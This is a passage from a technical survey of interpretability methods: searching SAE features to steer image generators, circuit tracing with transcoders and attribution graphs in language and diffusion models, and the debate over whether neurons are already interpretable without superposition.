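To make a dress red, a user has to find the right feature among thousands. Surkov and colleagues' ranking needs a second image that already has the desired change, and naming every feature in advance takes a lot of work. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for features with a text query instead.

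For each feature, a search program collects small patches from the 64 images that activate the feature most strongly, out of 10,000 generated images. SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, converts each patch into a vector. The program averages these vectors, giving more weight to stronger activations. To search for a feature, it converts the query into a vector in the same space and picks the feature whose average is closest.

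A query for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and looks for the feature closest to the difference. With either search, they add the direction of the single chosen feature at every denoising step, but only within the region that a segmentation network marked as the dress.

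They began by training 150 SAEs with 18,432 features each, covering two generators, five layers, three sparsity rules and five ways of preparing the activations. An SAE could reconstruct the activations almost perfectly and still be of little use for the search, as these TopK examples from the generator Nitro-1-PixArt show. Centring means starting the SAE's bias at the average activation, so that the features don't have to represent the average.

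| Layer and preparation | Variance explained | Features in use | Sampled features with enough patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no centring | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2, centring | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 14, no centring | 97.21% | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| 14, centring | 97.31% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 26, centring | 94.50% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

In the top row, fewer than 300 of the 18,432 features were in use. The final column is based on a random sample of 184 features, so 0.5 per cent represents one feature. The dictionary with the worst reconstruction in the table had by far the most features that could be inspected or searched for. This goes further than the dead features in FLUX, because here even nearly perfect reconstruction is almost no guide to the number of usable features.

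The steering test had 1,000 cases, covering 100 target concepts, such as "wooden table", in ten contexts each. Some prompts left the attribute open and others specified a conflicting one. Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to score how much better the marked region matched the query after steering. For comparison, they generated a second image from the same noise with a prompt that described the desired result, and used the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction. Unlike the search, this paired direction requires the target image. The table shows the score gains for the contrastive search, multiplied by 1,000.

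| Generator | Paired direction | Single feature, best dictionary | Single feature, average of 15 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 19.9 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 28.4 |

The best single features achieved 86, 78 and 86 per cent of the gain from the paired direction. Xu and colleagues reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries, without further training, for SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint imitates. The contrastive search outperformed the direct one with every dictionary, by an average of about 40 per cent on the two SANA models and 11 per cent on Nitro.

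These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For each case, the researchers tried several steering strengths and reported the highest-scoring one, which a user couldn't know in advance. They also used SigLIP 2 both to choose the feature and to score the result, so any quirk in how it scores "wooden" could raise the search method's score without making the table look more wooden to a person. The paired direction doesn't have this second advantage.

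Steering with one feature didn't always have smaller side effects either. The best dictionary changed the rest of the picture slightly less than the paired direction did on Nitro, but about 10 per cent more on both SANA models. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the search chooses a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what its direction does to later layers. In one example, doubling the steering strength didn't improve the dress but nearly doubled the change elsewhere.

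Having more searchable features improved steering only up to a point. With the L1 and JumpReLU rules, centring made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable and improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most TopK dictionaries already had more than 10,000 searchable features, and adding more had no consistent effect on steering.

### Removing a concept

A company may want to prevent its image generator from drawing certain things, such as a particular artist's style. SAeUron, a method by Cywiński and Deja (2025), uses SAE features to remove concepts from diffusion models. Tinaz and colleagues note that SAeUron trains one SAE for all denoising steps, whereas they train separate ones. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses SAEs to erase concepts.

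Removing something from an image seems to be harder than adding it. Surkov and colleagues' features had an advantage in every category except deleting objects, and when Shabalin and colleagues subtracted features in FLUX, they could remove only small details. Xu and colleagues used single features to suppress artistic styles, sometimes completely and sometimes only partially. One possible reason is that several features can contribute to the same object, so removing one feature may not remove the object.

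Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025) put their SAE in the text encoder instead, which changes the information the image network receives about the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues report that this method controlled images at least as well as other methods, even when users wrote prompts designed to get around it. They add that such an SAE is less likely to reveal the concepts the image network itself uses.

Reading a feature without changing it may be enough for assessment. Xu and colleagues found a single feature that could help identify nudity in generated images. They describe this as a controlled demonstration and say a real moderation system would need much more testing.

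### Language models that work by diffusion

Some language models also generate text by diffusion. They start with a row of masked positions, predict all the missing tokens at once, keep some of the predictions, mask the rest again and repeat. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. Because a diffusion model processes masked and visible tokens together, the paper trained separate SAEs on masked and visible positions.

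A common test of an SAE is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In ordinary language models the predictions got worse, as expected. In early layers of the diffusion models, a very sparse reconstruction sometimes improved the predictions. The replacement therefore doesn't always harm the model, but an improvement still means that the reconstruction has changed what the model does, so the features don't fully describe the original computation.

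Wang and colleagues then steered the models towards concepts such as those that the features appeared to represent. Their score is the gain in the concept plus 0.3 times the improvement in fluency. These are the results for Dream and Qwen at four of the six layers tested:

| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE for visible tokens | Dream, SAE for masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
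| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream's advantage was largest in the deepest layer, while Qwen did better in layer 14. Wang and colleagues conclude that steering during diffusion is often more effective. Part of the difference may come from how often they intervened, since they added the feature to every position in Dream at each of 30 denoising steps. Qwen and Dream are also different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diffusion.

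The features also changed differently depending on the order in which a diffusion model filled in its text. When it filled positions in random order, the most active features changed relatively little from step to step. They changed more at the beginning and then settled down when the model filled in its most confident predictions first.

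## How can the path from a prompt to an output be traced?

Steering with a feature shows how the feature affects the output, but not what activated it. Suppose an image generator draws a red stop sign although the prompt asks for a white one, and someone has found the feature for red. It would help to know which words activated that feature, and through which other features. Circuit tracing maps these influences for one input at a time. It produces an attribution graph, in which most nodes are features and the number on each edge is one node's contribution to another.

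### Replacing the MLPs

The main obstacle to tracing the path is the MLP, the block of ordinary neurons in each transformer layer. A sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The feature's effect on another feature after the MLP depends on all of those neurons and differs from input to input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by training a wider network, a transcoder, to stand in for the MLP. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes

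$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The L1 penalty is the same one that some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use, but a transcoder predicts the MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, explanation accuracy and how easily people could interpret the features.

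Each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate the feature. The decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what the feature adds to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The direct effect of a feature in layer 3 on one in layer 8 is therefore the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. Apart from normalisation, that dot product is the same for every prompt.

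Most of these fixed dot products are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to understand the whole network from them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that two features can have a large dot product even if they are never active together, in which case the connection never affects the output. They therefore mostly traced one prompt at a time.

### Freezing a single run

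Two other parts of a transformer are nonlinear. Attention weights depend on the input, and a normalisation step before each layer divides the vector by a measure of its size. The procedure removes both difficulties for one input:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the normalisation divisors and the MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add the difference between their outputs as a fixed error term.
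3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.

The result is called a local replacement model. On this prompt it gives the same output as the original, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Between one feature and the next there is now only multiplication and addition, so the input to any feature splits exactly into contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

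$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = (f^{\,s}_{\text{dec}})^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, f^{\,t}_{\text{enc}},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and the matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry a vector from one to the other. This form is for transcoders that each replace one layer. Adding up the contributions and a constant gives the target's preactivation, its value before the ReLU.

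In an invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The target is a "red" feature at one location in the image, with encoder vector (1, 2) and constant −1. The prompt asks for a white stop sign. A "stop sign" feature in the text has strength 4 and decoder vector (1, 1), and a "white" feature has strength 2 and decoder vector (1, −2). Attention copies half of each to the image location, and we ignore normalisation.

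| Source | What it adds at the location | Contribution to "red" |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop sign" feature | 0.5 × 4 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) | 6 |
| "White" feature | 0.5 × 2 × (1, −2) = (1, −2) | −3 |
| Noisy image | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Transcoder error | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Total | (4.5, 0.5) | 5.5 |

The preactivation is 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, so "red" is active despite the word "white". Doubling the strength of "white" would lower the preactivation to 1.5 and leave "red" active, but removing "stop sign" would lower it to −1.5 and switch "red" off. These predictions hold for the frozen model. In the real model, removing "stop sign" might also change how strongly the image location attends to "white", which the graph wouldn't show.

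### From edges to a graph

Each source has sources of its own, so the researcher repeats the calculation backwards through the layers. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning program then has to remove the unimportant ones.

To do that, it takes the absolute values of the contributions to each node and divides them by their total. In the example, "stop sign" supplies 6 out of 11.5, or 52 per cent. If some "road" feature supplied half the input to "stop sign", the path from "road" to "red" would have a strength of 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26. Adding up all the paths between every pair of nodes gives the influence matrix

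$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A$ now contains the normalised contributions. The program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the target.

Pruning makes a graph readable but leaves out some of what influenced the output. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, while the 55-node graph produced by their default setting scored 0.70.

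### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than ordinary transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version had Copenhagen features only in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide repetition that happens in the model.

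An 18-layer language model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs and no error terms was a rather poor copy of the original. It chose the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the original was very confident.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer as a single association, or it might first compute that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

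Researchers sorted the features in the graph into groups by hand. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes naming a capital. Both routes led to features that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut also bypassed some of these steps, so the model seems to use the shortcut and the longer path at the same time.

The graph was tested by pushing groups of features in the original model to negative values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

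In the most convincing test, researchers swapped the model's features for one state with those for another. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. When they ran the original prompt with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" features activated, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging a network can change its answer for many reasons, but it is hard to see why this swap would produce the capital of California unless the model used the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

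The interventions in the arithmetic example of Ameisen and colleagues had less predictable results. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path carries the last digit, but it didn't reliably predict how suppressing features would change that digit.

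In a broader test, they switched off one feature at a time in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph puts the effects in the right order. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers, so a single edge is better supported than a long chain of edges.

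Tracing works less well on most prompts than on the Dallas one. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Explaining where attention goes

Some of the failures come from freezing attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph for this prompt correctly shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which is what we want to know.

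Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer this. Before the scores become weights, an attention head's score for a pair of positions is a product involving the vectors at both. If each vector is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score is

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for bias and error},$$

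where $q$ is the position that looks back and $k$ the one it looks at. Each pair of features therefore makes its own contribution to the score.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", but only where it affected these heads' attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other names for an aunt. In a multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to a different option changed the model's choice.

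This extension gives up one of the main advantages of transcoders. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer's residual stream, so contributions that pass through an MLP are no longer linear. Their scores also don't fully explain an attention pattern, since the attention a word receives depends on the scores at other positions too, and it can receive the most because the others score badly.

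The OpenMOSS group replaced attention as well as the MLPs in the language model Qwen3-1.7B with sparse features. The resulting "complete replacement models" are now available on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* divides the space in which attention heads compare positions into a few components that people can interpret.

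### New targets and new models

Circuit tracing has become easier to use since 2025. Anthropic released open-source tools, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library behind them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library to trace circuits in language models, limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

Grouping the features remains slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to group them, and the annotations were already useful on 15 reference graphs. But the method ignores each feature's layer and position and the connections between features, which human analysts often use.

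Tracing can also explain targets other than an output token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the score of a probe, which measures how strongly the residual stream points in the direction of some concept. This could be more useful for assessment than explaining a single token, because a concept such as deception may not correspond to any particular token. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning.

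Researchers have also traced circuits outside language models, including in image classifiers and similar networks. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies vision transformers, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces circuits in a model that takes both images and text, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) does so in models of single-cell biology.

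### Tracing an image generator

In DifFRACT, Mazur and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion transformers. Most of their experiments use FLUX.1[schnell], which makes an image in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLPs, and the streams exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process text and image together.

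They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features per transcoder. Replacing all 32 MLPs with the transcoders, without error terms, kept the layout and style of the pictures but changed textures and other fine details.

The target of a graph is one feature at one location, layer and denoising step. For a target in the image stream, a typical graph had about 10,000 nodes, mostly because the same kinds of node recur at many locations. Adding up each feature's contributions over all locations reduced this to about 900 nodes, and pruning then reduced it to about 310. Computing one graph took roughly 40 minutes on a high-end GPU. Mazur and colleagues also switched off single features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's influence scores. The median rank correlation was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets.

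They first asked how the balance between text and image changes during generation. They traced 20 image features at each of the four steps and measured what share of the absolute contribution in each graph came from the text stream. They repeated this on FLUX.1[dev], a related model that takes 50 steps, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at matching noise levels.

| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
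|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The text stream's share has to start high, since the image is only noise at first. By the second step, the partly denoised image already reflects the prompt, and the graph counts whatever comes from that image as an image contribution, so the later fall in the text stream's share doesn't mean that the prompt stops mattering.

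Mazur and colleagues confirmed the timing by suppressing the text stream's cat features on 12 prompts for cats, with three random seeds each. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of the images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. This fits the earlier finding with SAEs that Stable Diffusion 1.4 determines an image's composition early.

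Suppressing the features meant multiplying their strength by −30, whereas an ordinary ablation would multiply it by zero. Transcoder features never have negative strengths in a normal run, so the intervention puts the network in an unusual state. The 72.2 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much the unmodified model depends on these features, but the comparison between early and late steps is still informative because both used the same multiplier.

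### The white stop sign

FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues traced a feature in the image stream that is active on red areas of any object. Text features associated with red things were active on the words "stop sign" and raised its activation, while features for "white" lowered it, but not enough to prevent a red sign.

If that is right, suppressing the red feature alone may not be enough, because the words keep reactivating red. They tested this on the stop sign, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Suppressing only the red feature fixed the colour in a minority of images. Also suppressing three of the text features from the graph fixed it in 26 to 30 of the 30 images of each object.

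But four interventions might work better than one, whichever features they target. So Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, with eight prompts and 30 seeds for each. One method picked the features most active on the prompt, another picked those more active on it than on a neutral prompt, and a third picked those that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature (co-activation). None of these methods requires a graph. All the interventions multiplied the features' strengths by −80, and one annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

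| Extra features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| None, red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's features gave the requested colour 5.4 points more often than co-activation's did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage was that they destroyed fewer objects, 13.8 per cent against 21.7. But this too is uncertain, because the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was no longer significant when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph's features had also worked on three of the eight prompts before this comparison began.

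Nearly all the damage came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry. The graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 images for that prompt, out of about 33 destroyed objects in total. Mazur and colleagues suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing everything associated with red also removes the strawberry.

The advantage was larger on the other two generators, where only the vision-language model scored the images. Among images that were red without intervention, changing the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9 per cent on FLUX.1[dev], against 62.7 per cent for co-activation, and destroyed 7.2 per cent of objects, against 31.3 per cent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features gave the right colour in 65.7 per cent, against 41.4 per cent, but destroyed a third of the objects. Overall, a graph seems to be a somewhat better guide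 than co-activation to which features to change, but its advantage on FLUX.1[schnell] is too small to justify the extra work if only colour matters.

### Connections that a feature list would miss

A graph can also reveal features that inhibit other features. In the graph of a cat feature, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. On prompts for dogs, suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog but produced a cat in only 1 of 36 images. Reversing the text feature alone never produced a cat. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36 images. They used different strengths in the combined test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding the text feature. Still, a search for features active on the word "cat" would have missed this feature.

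Tracing backwards can also find a place to intervene with fewer side effects. A feature in layer 12 was active on reflections in water and mirrors, and a similar feature in layer 11 dominated its graph. Suppressing the layer 11 feature weakened or removed the reflection in 44 images, and the water or mirror stayed intact in 38 of them. Suppressing the layer 12 feature weakened or removed it in 48 images, but the water or mirror stayed intact in only 18. The vision-language model's ratings also favored the layer 11 feature, although by those ratings suppressing it affected the reflection in only 16 images.

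Tracing sometimes locates a failure without explaining it. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", text features for emptiness were active on "without", but the generator usually drew a cat anyway. Strengthening these features raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75 to 12.5 per cent, while directly suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80 images. The text stream contains the information that there should be no cat, but this has little effect on the image, and we still don't know why.

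Mazur and colleagues found these cases through an exploratory search. They looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept the graphs that suggested something to test. They say they did not choose cases by whether the intervention later worked, but the results don't show how often a graph of a randomly chosen feature would be useful.

### What the graphs leave out

DifFRACT freezes attention, as the original method does, so its graphs show that information from "stop sign" reached a location in the image, but not why attention linked that location to those words. This is a serious gap for errors such as colouring the wrong object, because explaining them may require knowing why attention went to the wrong word.

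The graphs also leave part of each target's input unexplained. Mazur and colleagues calculated how the input divides up after pruning:

| Part of the target's input | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Errors | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| Prompt or noisy image, directly | 5.9% | 11.9% |
| Contributions too small to record | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| Removed by pruning | 5.8% | 4.4% |

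For image targets, the features account for less than half. The errors include what the transcoders failed to reproduce and features that the program found but did not trace further because it reached its computing limit, so more computing time would recover some of this. The shares are net, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

Errors matter most when they cluster on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. Someone assessing a model's safeguards would particularly want to understand how it handles prompts like this one.

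Finally, the graphs cover only part of the route to a finished image. They don't include the last three two-stream blocks of FLUX.1[schnell] or the 38 blocks after them. Each graph also starts from the noisy image at its own denoising step and doesn't trace how the earlier steps produced that image. Following the word "cat" from the prompt to the picture would require connecting the graphs from all four steps, which the method can't yet do.

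## Should a network be divided into neurons, learned features or pieces of its weights?

The features in an attribution graph come from a second network, whose errors leave part of the original network's computation unexplained. Neurons would avoid this problem because the original network computes their values itself. Many researchers had given up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, but several groups returned to them in 2026. Other researchers divide up the network's weights instead of its activations.

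The choice matters because the same network can have separable parts in one set of units and not in another. Take a layer of two neurons that has to represent whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a tree. It gives each of the three a direction, at 120 degrees to the others:

$$f_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0), \qquad f_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{tree}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

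The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the objects in the picture. The next layer estimates how much of each object is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that object's direction and replacing negative results with zero.

| In the picture | Neuron 1, neuron 2 | Estimates for cat, car, tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
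| Tree | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose every combination of the three objects can occur. Someone who knows the directions can then add or remove the car without leaving the model's normal range, and would report three separable parts. Someone who swaps neurons would report none, because swaps can take the model outside that range. For example, neuron 1 has the value 1 for a cat and neuron 2 has the value 0.87 for a car, but no picture produces both values together, so neither neuron is a module in the strict sense.

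### Why a network might store more features than it has neurons

This layer is a small example of superposition, because it represents three features with two neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. The table shows that, because of this overlap, an object comes through perfectly only when it is alone. Two together come through at half strength, and all three cancel out.

Whether overlapping directions are worth the error they introduce depends on how often the objects occur together. If each object is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Giving the cat and the car a neuron each and ignoring the tree would instead produce an expected error of $p$. Overlapping directions therefore reduce the error about 66-fold when each object appears in one picture in a hundred, but increase it slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56,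 when each appears in half of all pictures.

*Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks make the same tradeoff. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

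That proves superposition can happen when a network has to compress its input. The evidence that it happens in large networks was less direct. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and people who examined the last layer could make sense of almost none of its neurons. In the same network, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

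Anthropic researchers also tried to eliminate superposition by training models with SoLU, an activation function that penalises it. The neurons became easier to interpret, but the model performed worse. An extra normalisation step restored its performance, though the researchers suspected it did this partly by allowing superposition in weak activations. If so, a neuron's strongest activations may be easy to interpret while its weak ones represent other features.

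### Circuits made of neurons

If each neuron mixed many unrelated concepts, a circuit made of neurons should need far more parts than one made of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). The model had to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". Some sentences had a distracting noun between the two, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence types, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

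Their measure $m$ is the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate part set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also do the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, which should score 0. Suppose the whole model's margin is 5 and the fully averaged model's is 1. A circuit that gives 4.6 on its own scores 0.9, and if the rest of the model gives 1.4 without it, the rest scores 0.1.

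The result depended heavily on where they recorded the neurons. An MLP expands its input into a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then projects the list back down to the width of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the numbers after that projection, which mixes the neurons together. Using the activations from before the projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

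SAE features still had a slight advantage until Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the neurons. Their new method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by its influence on the verb margin, which is calculated in a copy of the model with the nonlinear steps frozen, much as in circuit tracing. About 200 neurons chosen this way were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, in a model with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position.

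They then repeated the Dallas experiment, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their tracing program returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions, and these fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with transcoder features in a different model. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. One neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

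This is good evidence that some neurons have recognisable functions, but weaker evidence that whole neuron circuits are readable, because the 23 neurons were selected for being readable and make up only 9 per cent of the circuit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task, so features may have offered little beyond what neurons did.

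### The claim that networks are already clean

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the people who found the car-and-dog circuit, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. According to the essay, no later part of InceptionV1 decodes the combination of dog neurons as a hidden car, so the circuit does not do what the hypothesis requires. Cammarata also never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

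The cat-and-car neuron has been reinterpreted in a similar way. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars have in common. This is plausible for a classifier built from edges and curves, but such explanations are easy to produce after the fact because almost any two objects share some shape. A fair test would measure the neuron's response to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and to cats and cars with the V hidden.

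The retraining experiments are more persuasive. Cammarata blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on faults in its architecture. When the model was retrained with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In the smaller ones a single neuron covered many kinds of car, and in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific kinds. Superposition predicts that a small network will instead put unrelated things together in one neuron.

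For language models, the essay offers an estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In older networks a neuron's activation was usually zero or positive, but many current models use gated neurons, which compute

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

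and add $a\,w$ to the residual stream. Here $x$ is the input and $g$, $u$ and $w$ are fixed lists of weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative numbers, so the first factor works roughly as an on-off gate, while the second can have either sign. The neuron can therefore add its output vector $w$ or subtract it, and the audit counts the two separately.

Counting by poles makes a high score easier to reach. Neuron 2 in the toy layer responds to cars when positive and trees when negative, so it counts as two clean poles even though cars and trees are unrelated. Neuron 1 responds to cats when positive, and to both cars and trees when negative. Three of the four poles in that layer therefore respond to only one thing each, although the layer was built to show superposition. The 90 per cent figure may well be right, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out superposition.

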